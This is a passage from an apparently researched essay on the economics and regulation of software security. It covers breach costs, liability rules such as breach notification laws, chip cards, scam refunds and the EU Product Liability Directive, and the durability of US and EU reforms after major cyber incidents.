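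Jason Spaltro, Sony's executive director of information security, reasoned the same way: "I will not invest $10 million to avoid a possible $1 million loss." This is hard to fault as a calculation about Sony's own money. Maréchal and colleagues cite Sasha Romanosky's study of more than 12,000 incidents, in which the average cost to the company was $6 million but the median was only $170,000. That median is about as much as a typical company's annual IT security budget. McGarry concludes that companies should be wary of overinvesting in cybersecurity and should follow regulations and standard practice.

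Breached companies do react. Kamiya and colleagues compared them with similar companies over the three years before and after an attack that exposed financial information. The breached companies' boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor risk across the whole company, and bonuses fell by 5 percentage points as a share of the chief executive's pay, although total pay did not change significantly. The companies also strengthened their IT. This is a kind of self-correction, but it came after the harm, and companies don't always learn from one another's breaches. Criminals attacked Home Depot with a variant of the malware used against another retailer, Target, the year before.

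Investors may also be poorly placed to apply more pressure. According to a faculty commentary from NYU Stern, institutional managers control most shares, and index funds hold companies in fixed proportions regardless of their security records. An investor who owns the whole market has little reason to sell one retailer after a breach, and might do better to press all retailers to improve their security.

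A company's share price can't capture losses that fall on other people. Richardson, Smith and Watson found that breaches had a small average effect on companies. They contrast this with the $57 billion or more that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy in 2016, and conclude that the harm falls on the wider economy and private citizens. Event studies also leave out unlisted companies, breaches that nobody discovers, and volunteer projects such as Apache Struts. According to Ford and colleagues, Richardson, Smith and Watson doubt that companies will change their security spending unless breaches become dramatically more expensive or regulators force them to.

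## What happened when the law moved the cost of insecurity

If companies neglect security because breaches cost them little, a rule that makes them pay more for breaches should change what they do. Researchers have studied the results of several rules that moved such losses from one party to another. Few of those rules applied to software makers, whose contracts and the general law protect them from most claims.

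### How software makers avoid the cost

Microsoft states in its licence for Visual Studio Code, a free code editor, that users "bear the risk of using it" and can recover "only direct damages up to U.S. $5.00". Sellers of business software usually accept more liability, but often cap it at about a year's fees. Suppose a hotel pays $20,000 a year for its booking system, and a flaw in it leads to a breach that costs the hotel $600,000. Under such a cap, the seller would owe at most $20,000, about 3% of the loss.

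The hotel's guests never agreed to the contract, so its disclaimer doesn't bind them. They could try to sue the maker for negligence, but most US states follow some version of the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses. Someone who loses $400 because a flawed program exposed their bank details usually can't sue the program's maker, though they could sue a kettle's maker if a faulty kettle burned their hand. The rule exists partly because one accident can cost thousands of people money, and partly because courts expect buyers and sellers to divide financial risks by contract, which the guests had no chance to do.

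The best-studied changes in liability moved losses among banks, shops, customers and breached companies. They are good tests of whether incentives affect security, but they provide only indirect evidence about how software makers would respond.

### Refunds at cash machines

Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* describes the research behind the comparison between American and British cash machines. The American rule, which put the burden of proof on the bank, followed a case in which a court believed a customer over her bank's experts. False claims by customers under this rule cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year.

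British banks, which could reject complaints, kept no central record of them and so couldn't monitor patterns of fraud. When bank employees stole cards, most of the withdrawals took place at machines near the customer's home, and the banks took this as a sign that the customer had been careless.

In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day, or about 1 in 1.5 million. Under pressure from lawsuits by hundreds of bank customers, the estimate rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson's guess was 1 in 10,000. Liability may therefore improve security partly by giving companies a reason to find out how often they fail.

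Anderson was advising the customers in the lawsuit, so he was not a neutral observer. He relied on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, statements from victims, and published work. *Information Security Economics*, a later paper by Anderson and Moore, says only that British fraud "may have been" a case of moral hazard, in which people take less care because somebody else bears the loss.

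### Laws that make companies admit breaches

California's breach notification law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every US state had one. These laws require a company to tell people when it has lost their data. They move only a small part of the cost of a breach onto the company, mainly the expense of sending notices and the damage to its reputation. Legislators hoped that companies would improve their security and that people who received a notice would protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit reports.

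States passed data breach disclosure laws in different years, so researchers could compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used identity theft reports that victims sent to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They compared how reports changed in states that had just passed a law and in similar states without one, and attributed the difference to the law. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average.

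The size of this effect is uncertain. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports that an early version of the study, with data only up to 2007, found a reduction of about 2%. A later draft by Romanosky and colleagues estimated 5.7%, with an error range of 1.7% to 9.8%, and found no extra effect from stricter laws. The data don't separate thefts that began with a breach from those that began with a stolen wallet. Victims may also report more thefts once a new law puts the subject in the news, although the result held after an attempt to adjust for this.

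Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, covered the laws' whole history and found that their effects depended on the details.

| What the law required | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic notice to the people affected | Down 3% to 5% |
| Notice to state regulators | Down about 10% |
| Notice even if the stolen data was encrypted | Down about 10% |
| Notice even if the company thought the risk was low | Up about 5% |

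Giving victims a right to sue had about as small an effect as requiring basic notice. Kesari concludes that provisions that help people limit the harm work best, while those meant to punish companies through their reputations may backfire. This fits what Hydari and colleagues found at Home Depot, which lost no measurable sales after its breach. They suspect that notification laws are ineffective, because the laws rely mainly on companies' fear of losing customers.

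Researchers who counted breaches found no fall in their number or size after states passed these laws. That count is hard to interpret, because the laws also revealed breaches that companies would once have kept quiet. But if security didn't improve, any fall in identity theft must have come largely from people protecting themselves, and many don't. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring they were offered.

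### Chip cards

In October 2015 the American card networks changed who pays for fraud with counterfeit cards. If a criminal used a fake version of a chip card in a shop that had no chip reader, the shop now bore the loss instead of the bank that issued the card. If both the bank and the shop had adopted chips, or neither had, the bank still paid. This was a private rule, not a law, but a shop that accepted cards could hardly avoid it.

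Purchases that involved both a chip card and a chip reader rose from under 5% of in-person credit and ordinary debit card payments in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025). The Federal Reserve (2018) found that losses from counterfeit cards fell from $3 billion in 2015 to $2.6 billion in 2016.

The results over a longer period are much less impressive. Hayashi compared debit card networks that traditionally ask for a PIN with those, such as Visa and Mastercard, that traditionally asked for a signature.

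| Fraud per $10,000 of in-person debit purchases | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards, signature networks | $9.00 | $9.10 |
| Counterfeit cards, PIN networks | $3.20 | $1.70 |
| Lost or stolen cards, signature networks | $1.60 | $4.50 |
| Lost or stolen cards, PIN networks | $1.10 | About $1.60 |

Criminals can copy a card's magnetic stripe and put a deliberately damaged chip on the fake, so that the shop's terminal reads the stripe instead. A stolen card is also easy to use if nobody asks for a PIN, and in 2018 the signature networks stopped requiring even a signature. In France and Australia, counterfeit fraud was only about 10 cents per $10,000 in 2021.

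The rule rewarded shops for installing chip readers, whether or not fraud fell. Shops installed them but couldn't make card networks require PINs. *Visa, Mastercard Push Fraud Costs Onto Merchants*, a bulletin from the Merchants Payments Coalition, a lobby group for shops, cites Federal Reserve figures on losses from all debit card fraud. Merchants bore 49.9% of these losses in 2023, up from 46.9% in 2021, while the share borne by the banks that issue the cards fell from 33.4% to 28.3%.

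Some fraud also moved online, where a chip offers no protection. In Britain, which adopted chips and PINs earlier, fraud without a physical card reached £409.4 million in 2017, according to King (2019). That was 72% of all British card fraud. American losses from remote card fraud rose from $3.4 billion in 2015 to $4.6 billion in 2016, an increase three times as large as the fall in counterfeit fraud.

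However, people were also shopping online more. In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration*, Hayashi (2025) looked at remote debit card fraud as a share of spending. On the signature networks, it rose from $14.30 per $10,000 in 2013 to $16.90 in 2015, before the new rule could have had much effect. It then rose by less than $2 over the next two years. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because fraud in shops was still easy. The chip card rule therefore seems to have changed what shops bought far more than it reduced fraud.

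### Refunds for scam victims

Card rules usually protect customers from payments they didn't authorise, but offer much less protection when a criminal persuades them to send money. Tyler Moore, a security economist, approved a PayPal request for $789.99 because he thought his wife had bought something. When he reported the scam, PayPal closed the case within 18 minutes on the grounds that he had made the payment himself.

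In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, Moore divides the losses people report to the FBI according to who usually has to pay. Reported losses fell from $915 million in 2021 to $628 million in 2023 for crimes where banks and other intermediaries are usually liable, such as those using stolen card numbers. They rose from $6.7 billion to $11.5 billion for crimes where victims usually bear the loss. Moore argues that banks fight the frauds they have to pay for and that criminals move to the frauds victims pay for.

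He may be right, but the two groups contain different crimes. A bank can spot a stolen card number from unusual purchases, whereas the victim of an investment scam wants the payment to go through. Banks may also have accepted liability for the kinds of fraud they found easier to stop. And a customer who gets a refund has less reason to contact the FBI, which would make losses in the first group look smaller than they are.

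Since 7 October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund people whom criminals trick into making a bank transfer within the country, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so the receiving firm has a reason to keep criminals from opening accounts. Firms may deduct up to £100 from a refund and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to vulnerable customers.

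The first results are mixed. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reported that losses from these scams were 12% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, although there were fewer cases. A few large investment scams can change the total a lot, so the increase doesn't show that the rule failed. Many banks had already been refunding victims under a voluntary code since 2019, so the rule changed their incentives less than it might seem. Guaranteed refunds could also make customers less careful, though the small cost of false claims in America suggests that abuse need not be a large problem.

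### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union is about to move some of the cost onto software makers. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own laws, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. The German justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. An injured person generally can't rely on a directive in a lawsuit against a private company until their country has put it into national law.

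In the laboratory markets, liability worked well partly because a computer enforced it. But under the directive, a claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a kind of harm the directive covers, and that the defect caused that harm. They don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

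Proving a defect in complex software could be impossible for an ordinary person, so the directive makes it easier. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume one if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Those rules could include the security requirements in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

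Makers can't disclaim this liability in a contract or escape it because a hacker exploited the flaw. They can also be liable for failing to supply a security update. They have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. AI tools that find flaws cheaply could make that defence harder to use.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Only individuals can claim, and they mostly cannot claim for property or data they use only for work. The directive also excludes purely financial losses and violations of privacy. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

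These limits exclude much of the harm that insecure software does. If a hacker turns off a family's heating through a flaw in their thermostat and the pipes burst, the family can claim for the damage. But if a booking system leaks a hotel's guest list, the hotel can't claim because it is a company, and most guests can't because they have lost only privacy or money. Similarly, a person could claim if an AI agent destroyed their family photographs, but a business whose database it deleted would have to rely on its contract or other laws.

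### Whether software makers should be liable

Supporters of software liability mostly want a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions, rather than a duty to pay for every breach. Schneier's *On Software Liabilities* quotes his 2003 argument that the owner of a hacked network bears the entire cost of an attack, even though the software maker and the attacker share the blame. Courts already divide responsibility for car accidents among drivers, carmakers and others. People also accept that restaurants should sometimes be responsible for food poisoning, even though no restaurant can prevent every case.

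Schneier recommends a proposal by Jim Dempsey that sorts flaws by how hard they are to find. A software maker would be liable for easy flaws that it should have found and fixed. This minimum standard could draw on MITRE's list of common flaw types. The maker would not be liable for flaws that nobody could reasonably have expected it to find. For flaws in between, a safe harbour would protect the maker from liability if it had followed good development practices. Tsoy's model provides some support for this approach, because in the model liability increases safety spending only when it applies to accidents that the spending can prevent.

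Critics expect a safe harbour to encourage box-ticking, and the chip card rule gives them some support. Shops bought the equipment that released them from liability, and on some networks counterfeit fraud was as common six years later as before. Dempsey's proposal limits this danger for easily avoided flaws, because vendors would be liable for those even if their paperwork was good.

In *Avoiding Liability*, Shostack (2005) describes the worry that large companies will shape the standard practices that limit liability and then find them easier to follow than small rivals do. A small firm might have to spend as much on lawyers and audits as on its first product. Shostack prefers signals of quality, such as an independent security review, which a maker of good software can afford more easily than a maker of bad software. He concedes that buyers will ignore such signals when a product does something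 they can't get elsewhere, and that liability may make more sense in those markets.

Open-source software poses a similar problem. The volunteers who wrote Apache Struts earned nothing from Equifax and could not have paid for its breach, so liability might have led them to stop publishing their work. The EU exempts non-commercial developers but holds a company liable for free code it builds into a product it sells. That gives the company a reason to check the code or pay someone to maintain it.

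The hardest question for a court is how many flaws, and of what kind, make a program defective. Robert Thau, commenting on Schneier's post, pointed out that programmers can understand a type of flaw and still be unable to find every instance. This objection is weaker now, because AI systems find flaws by the hundred and let a maker search its code far more thoroughly than it could a few years ago. But the standard of reasonable care will also change quickly. A court that hears a case in 2029 about a program released in early 2026 will have to decide whether its maker should have found a flaw that the tools of late 2026 could find easily.

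## Government reform after major cyber incidents

Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety regulation to fill the gaps that market forces leave. If they are right, costly cyber incidents should push governments to act even where companies don't. Several of the largest incidents of the past decade hit the US government, which gave it a motive to act and first-hand knowledge. The two tests for each reform that followed are whether it bound the companies that write software and whether it was still in force five years later, or is in force today if it is newer than that.

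### The theft of US personnel records

In June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on US government staff, announced that hackers had broken in. They had taken the records of about 21.5 million people, including background checks that list debts, foreign contacts and psychiatric treatment. The hackers had used a contractor's stolen login, and the agency rarely asked users for a second proof of identity, such as a smart card.

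The agency's director resigned, and in December Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. The act shields companies from lawsuits over sharing information about attacks with the government or one another. Sharing is voluntary, and the act requires nothing of software makers.

Congress also told agencies to encrypt sensitive data and require a second proof of identity. Progress was slow, and in May 2021 the executive order *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) gave agencies another 180 days to adopt both measures.

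The information-sharing act lasted its full ten years. It lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that a year later the act was about to expire again, in December 2026, and three dozen business groups were asking for another ten years. Companies have an obvious reason to support the law, because it protects them from lawsuits and imposes no requirements on them.

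### SolarWinds and the supplier attestations

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. In 2020 Russian spies inserted their own code into Orion's updates, so the customers at risk were those who had followed the usual advice to install updates promptly. About 18,000 customers installed the code, and the spies used that access to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

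The executive order of May 2021 was largely a response to SolarWinds. A president can't regulate software makers by executive order, so the order relied on the government's power as a large buyer of software. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to list secure development practices and agencies to buy from suppliers that followed them.

The details came in a memo from the White House budget office, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022). Before using a product, an agency had to obtain an attestation, a signed statement that the supplier followed the listed practices. An agency could demand an outside assessment of an important product, but otherwise the supplier's signed statement was enough. A supplier that didn't follow one of the practices could explain how it limited the risk and submit a plan for improvement. If the agency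 was satisfied, it could still use the product.

The memo gave CISA 120 days to write a standard form. CISA and the budget office released it in March 2024, 18 months after the memo (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026).

In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden signed an order to add the attestations to the government's purchasing regulations. Suppliers would have had to send them to CISA with supporting evidence, and CISA would have built a system to check them, according to the National Law Review. This would have fixed the scheme's main weakness, which was that hardly anybody verified what suppliers signed.

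President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025 with the order *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), which kept NIST's work on voluntary guidance. The White House said the deleted provisions had micromanaged technical decisions that agencies could make better themselves (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Modifies Cybersecurity Requirements to Be Imposed on Federal Contractors*, 2025).

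The budget office then cancelled the attestation requirement in January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), the office's director called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still use the form or ask for a list of a product's components, but they don't have to. The requirement ended less than five years after the order that led to it, and the standard form had been mandatory for at most 22 months.

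"Unproven" is fair, since nobody has shown that the attestations made software safer, and companies can comply with a requirement without achieving its purpose, as the chip card rule showed. I find "burdensome" more doubtful. Steve Lipner, who directs SAFECode, an industry group for secure software development, writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that his group did not find the attestation especially burdensome, because any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. His main complaint was that the form covered too few of NIST's practices. He also expects suppliers to waste effort if each agency now creates its own form.

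Lipner's argument implies that attestation changed little at the best companies. Any benefit had to come from weaker suppliers, which were also the most likely to sign a form that nobody checked.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also sued SolarWinds in 2023, accusing it of misleading investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

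Trump's June 2025 order kept one requirement for manufacturers. It directed officials to change the purchasing rules so that, by 4 January 2027, companies selling consumer smart devices to the government must put the Cyber Trust Mark on them. No product carries the label yet, so the government will probably miss that date.

### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021 criminals encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. Drivers queued for petrol, and some stations ran out. The criminals had broken in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password.

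The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees security for pipelines as well as airports. Within three weeks of the May 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, it ordered major pipeline operators to report cyberattacks, and in July it ordered them to take specific security measures. Operators complained that the second directive was too rigid. The TSA rewrote it in 2022 to specify results, such as keeping office networks separate from the equipment that runs the pipeline, and let each operator choose how to achieve them.

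The directives expire after about a year unless the TSA renews them. It has renewed them under presidents of both parties, and the 2025 renewals ran into 2026, almost five years after the first directive. In November 2024 the TSA proposed permanent rules to replace the directives.

Congress also passed a law in March 2022 that will require companies in critical industries to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The requirement takes effect only once CISA issues detailed rules, and in late 2025 CISA expected to finish them in May 2026, more than four years after the law passed. The law and the TSA directives apply to the companies that run important systems, and neither sets security standards for the software those companies buy.

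### The review board and Microsoft

The 2021 order also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts loosely modelled on the agency that investigates air crashes. The board could not compel testimony and could only make recommendations. The order required it to review the SolarWinds intrusions first, but it never published a review of them. Its first report, in 2022, was about a flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs.

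The board's third and best-known review concerned Microsoft. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials for email accounts. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to CIO Dive. The department detected the breach because it had paid Microsoft extra for detailed activity logs, which cheaper subscriptions lacked.

In April 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2023 Microsoft Exchange intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes its finding that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors and urged Microsoft to publish a plan for reform.

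Microsoft had begun a security programme in November 2023 and expanded it considerably after the report. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority. The company tied part of senior executives' pay to security, moved signing keys into better-protected hardware, and said it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work. It had also agreed after the intrusion to give more customers the detailed logs for free.

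Microsoft's response is one of the better examples of a software maker acting after a damaging failure, but lost sales alone do not explain it. A government panel had publicly embarrassed the company, and the government, one of its largest customers, kept buying its products.

It is hard to tell how much safer those products became. In July 2025, hackers broke into several hundred organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. The company's first patch had not fully fixed those flaws. The large number of old flaws that AI found in 2026 also suggests that much work remained after two years of extra effort.

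In January 2025, soon after Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board along with those of its other advisory committees. The board had been investigating the Salt Typhoon intrusions into American telephone networks and never published a report on them. Toby Murray called the dismissals a risky move in *Trump has fired a major cyber security investigations body*.

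Some members of Congress now want a replacement. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven attacks, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). In November, after the wave of outages, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

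### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a group of hackers working for the Chinese government. By late 2024, US officials had found it in the networks of at least eight American communications companies, as part of a campaign that affected dozens of countries. The hackers had reached some of the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. A letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) cites officials who said the hackers could locate millions of people.

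The hackers relied on publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, according to the FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). The Record reports that Biden administration officials said the campaign would have been "far riskier, harder and costlier" for China if companies had followed minimum practices, such as installing patches promptly and requiring a second proof of identity from administrators.

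On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of president, the FCC ruled that carriers already had a legal duty to secure their networks against unlawful interception. It based the ruling on a 1994 wiretapping law and said that carriers were unlikely to meet the duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords. The ruling took effect at once. The FCC also proposed requiring a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators, to write and follow cybersecurity plans.

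Three trade associations representing mobile, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling in February. In October they described voluntary steps carriers had taken since the attacks, such as patching faster and looking harder for intruders. On 20 November the FCC voted 2–1 to rescind the ten-month-old ruling and withdrew the proposed rules. In a *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (USTelecom, 2025), the associations said the ruling had only made it harder to keep networks safe.

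The new FCC majority argued that the ruling was unlawful and ineffective. The legal argument is reasonable, though no court has tested it. Congress wrote the 1994 law mainly to let police carry out wiretaps, and the earlier FCC had stretched it to cover how carriers run their entire networks.

The claim that collaboration works better is weaker, because the evidence comes largely from the carriers, which took these steps "where practical and commensurate with the risk". If a carrier later stops patching quickly, it will have broken a promise but won't face a penalty under the ruling.

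### What remains in Washington

CISA has lost much of the staff it would need to check suppliers' claims. *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported a plan to remove about 1,300 people and linked increased scrutiny of the agency to White House anger over its supposed role in suppressing conservative views. By September 2026, about 1,000 workers, roughly a third of the staff, had left, and House Democrats had introduced a bill to assess whether the agency could still do its job, according to *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026).

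In October 2026, CISA published a ten-page plan for the years to 2030. Starks (2026), in *CISA publishes strategy with eye on the next four years*, reports that the plan largely reaffirms the agency's existing roles. CISA is to start reviewing its core services within 60 days, make changes over the following 180 days and report on progress after a year. On software, it promises guidance and best practices. Critics told Starks that many of the budget cuts had fallen on the work the plan emphasises.

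The agency still has an acting director, though Trump has nominated Palantir's security chief, Michael LoSapio, to lead it. The White House's cybersecurity chief, who clashed with other officials over AI security, is also leaving, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026).

In July 2026 the administration also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse intended to centralise the sharing and patching of flaws that AI finds (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). If it works, software makers should hear about flaws sooner, and customers should know which patches to install first. That would help with the shortage of time created by the large number of discoveries. But a clearinghouse deals with flaws after the software has shipped, so it gives makers little reason to write safer code.

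The Secure by Design pledge, CISA's best-known effort to influence how companies write software, was voluntary. Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy had gone further and called for a law to make software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress never passed one.

### The European Union

The EU has moved more slowly than the White House but has gone much further. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The worm used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. In June, the Russian military released the NotPetya malware through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

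The EU's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, requires organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health care and transport, to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents. They must send an initial warning within 24 hours. The most important organisations can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher. NIS2 covers cloud providers and some other technology companies, but it mainly governs organisations that use software. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and in November the European Commission began legal proceedings against 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline.

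The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies directly to companies that make software and connected devices, wherever they are based, if they sell in the EU. National governments don't have to pass their own versions. From 11 December 2027, a maker must:

- assess a product's security risks and design it to limit them
- sell it with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities
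- test it regularly and keep a list of its software components
- supply free security updates for as long as customers are likely to use it, which normally means at least five years.

Most makers may certify their own products, though firewalls and some other sensitive products generally need an outside assessment. National authorities can order a company to withdraw an unsafe product from sale. They can fine a maker that breaks the main duties up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €10 billion could be fined €250 million. Unlike damages under the Product Liability Directive, a fine doesn't require a victim to prove a loss.

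The first major duty took effect on schedule on 11 September 2026. Makers must now report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. If a router maker learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that criminals are using a flaw in its routers, it must warn the authorities by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and send more details by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The duty also covers products already on the market.

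Makers must report a flaw only once they know that attackers are exploiting it, so a company that avoids looking for attacks will have less to report. The ban on selling products with known flaws gives companies a similar reason not to look for flaws, although the testing requirement should limit this.

A product placed on the market before December 2027 is mostly exempt from the other duties unless its maker substantially changes it. The act also usually doesn't cover services that run entirely in a web browser, such as some hotel booking systems, though NIS2 may cover their providers.

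A delay is still possible. Some of the technical standards that makers can use to show compliance are not due until the end of October 2027, six weeks before the main duties begin. The Commission also showed that it will reconsider such dates when it proposed in November 2025 to postpone parts of the EU's AI Act.

### Why the American reforms did not last

The Cyber Resilience Act is the only reform in the table that directly requires software makers in general to build secure products.

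| Incident | Reform | Did it bind software makers? | Was it in force five years later, or is it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel records, 2015 | Information-sharing act, 2015 | No | Yes, but it lapsed briefly after ten years and was due to expire again in December 2026 |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Supplier attestations, 2022 | Only if they sold to the government | No, cancelled in 2026 |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Cyber Safety Review Board, 2021 | No | No, members dismissed in 2025 |
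| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Pipeline directives, 2021 | No | Nearly; the 2025 renewals ran into 2026 |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | FCC ruling, 2025 | No | No, withdrawn after ten months |
| WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017 | NIS2, 2022 | Mostly no | Yes, though many countries applied it late |
| WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017 | Cyber Resilience Act, 2024 | Yes | Yes, but most duties start in December 2027 |

Some of these reforms do poorly on this test. The hackers who breached the Office of Personnel Management and Colonial Pipeline used stolen or poorly protected logins, so it made sense to impose rules on the organisations that had been careless. The lack of any lasting duty on suppliers after SolarWinds is much harder to explain, because the attackers in that case got in through the supplier.

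The change of president in 2025 explains much of the reversal, because the attestations, the review board and the FCC ruling all rested on decisions that a new administration or its appointees could undo without Congress. The reforms were also slow. The plan to have CISA check attestations came nearly four years after the 2021 order, in the last week of Biden's presidency. EU laws are slow too, but repealing one requires a new Commission proposal and the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

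But the new administration kept some of the measures it could have cancelled. It renewed the pipeline directives, perhaps because voters remember queues for petrol, while few people noticed that Russian spies had read the Treasury's email. Espionage does real harm, but it rarely produces victims who demand a new rule. Visible harm doesn't guarantee new rules either. After the CrowdStrike outage stranded airline passengers around the world in 2024, Congress held a hearing but passed no law on software quality.

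Lobbying probably mattered most at the FCC, which did what the trade associations had asked, but the new majority may have wanted to withdraw the ruling anyway. Lobbying is a less convincing explanation for the end of the attestations, because SAFECode was willing to accept them. Companies may most strongly oppose rules that would force them to change what they do, and the attestations required relatively little of large suppliers.

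It is hard to prove that an incident caused the law that followed it. President Biden issued the 2021 executive order on cybersecurity five days after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, but officials had been preparing it since the SolarWinds breach. Congress had debated information-sharing bills for years before the theft of personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management. The EU adopted its first directive on network security in 2016, the year before WannaCry. The European Commission cited WannaCry when it proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, but it also cited later attacks and the need for one set of rules across the single market.

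The incidents may mainly have sped up laws that officials had already drafted. If so, how soon a government acts after a disaster depends partly on whether a bill is ready, and not only on how much damage was done.

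## Results of security pledges and memory-safe languages

Some software makers have made their products more secure, or promised to, when no law required it. Their record tests the self-correction argument more directly than government reform does, because the argument is about what companies do for their own reasons.

### The Secure by Design pledge

CISA began its Secure by Design campaign in April 2023. The Biden White House wanted to move the burden of security from users to technology companies, and CISA tried to do this by persuasion. In May 2024 it launched a pledge for makers of business software. Signers promised to work in good faith over the following year towards seven goals, which CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* describes with examples.

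| Goal | What a company might do |
|---|---|
| More customers using a second proof of identity | Turn it on by default |
| Fewer default passwords | Give each device its own random password |
| Fewer flaws of a whole type | Publish a plan to move to a memory-safe language |
| More customers installing patches | Make updates automatic |
| A policy for people who report flaws | Promise not to sue researchers who follow it |
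| Complete and prompt public records of flaws | State the type of mistake in every record |
| Better evidence of intrusions | Include activity logs in the basic version |

Sixty-eight companies signed the pledge at its launch, and more than 250 had signed within its first year, according to Easterly's *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*. By September 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 signers, including Microsoft, Cisco, CrowdStrike and BeyondTrust.

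The pledge was easy to keep. Companies could choose which types of flaw to reduce and which products to start with. A vendor with 40 products could remove default passwords from three, publish a plan for the other 37, and count that as progress. CISA only encouraged companies that had made no progress to explain why. The pledge was not legally binding, and CISA neither enforced it nor checked whether signers kept it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA originally wanted firmer commitments, but industry executives pushed back.

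Signers published progress reports, which CISA collected on its website. Easterly praised Google for work that matched the goals and Microsoft for its report on the security programme it began in 2023. These reports are weak evidence that the pledge worked, because each company chose what to measure and Microsoft's programme began before the pledge. Many signers also sell security products, so they had other reasons to look careful. A fair test would compare signers with similar companies that didn't sign, before and after May 2024. Even then, a count of disclosed flaws would be a poor measure, as CISA warned.

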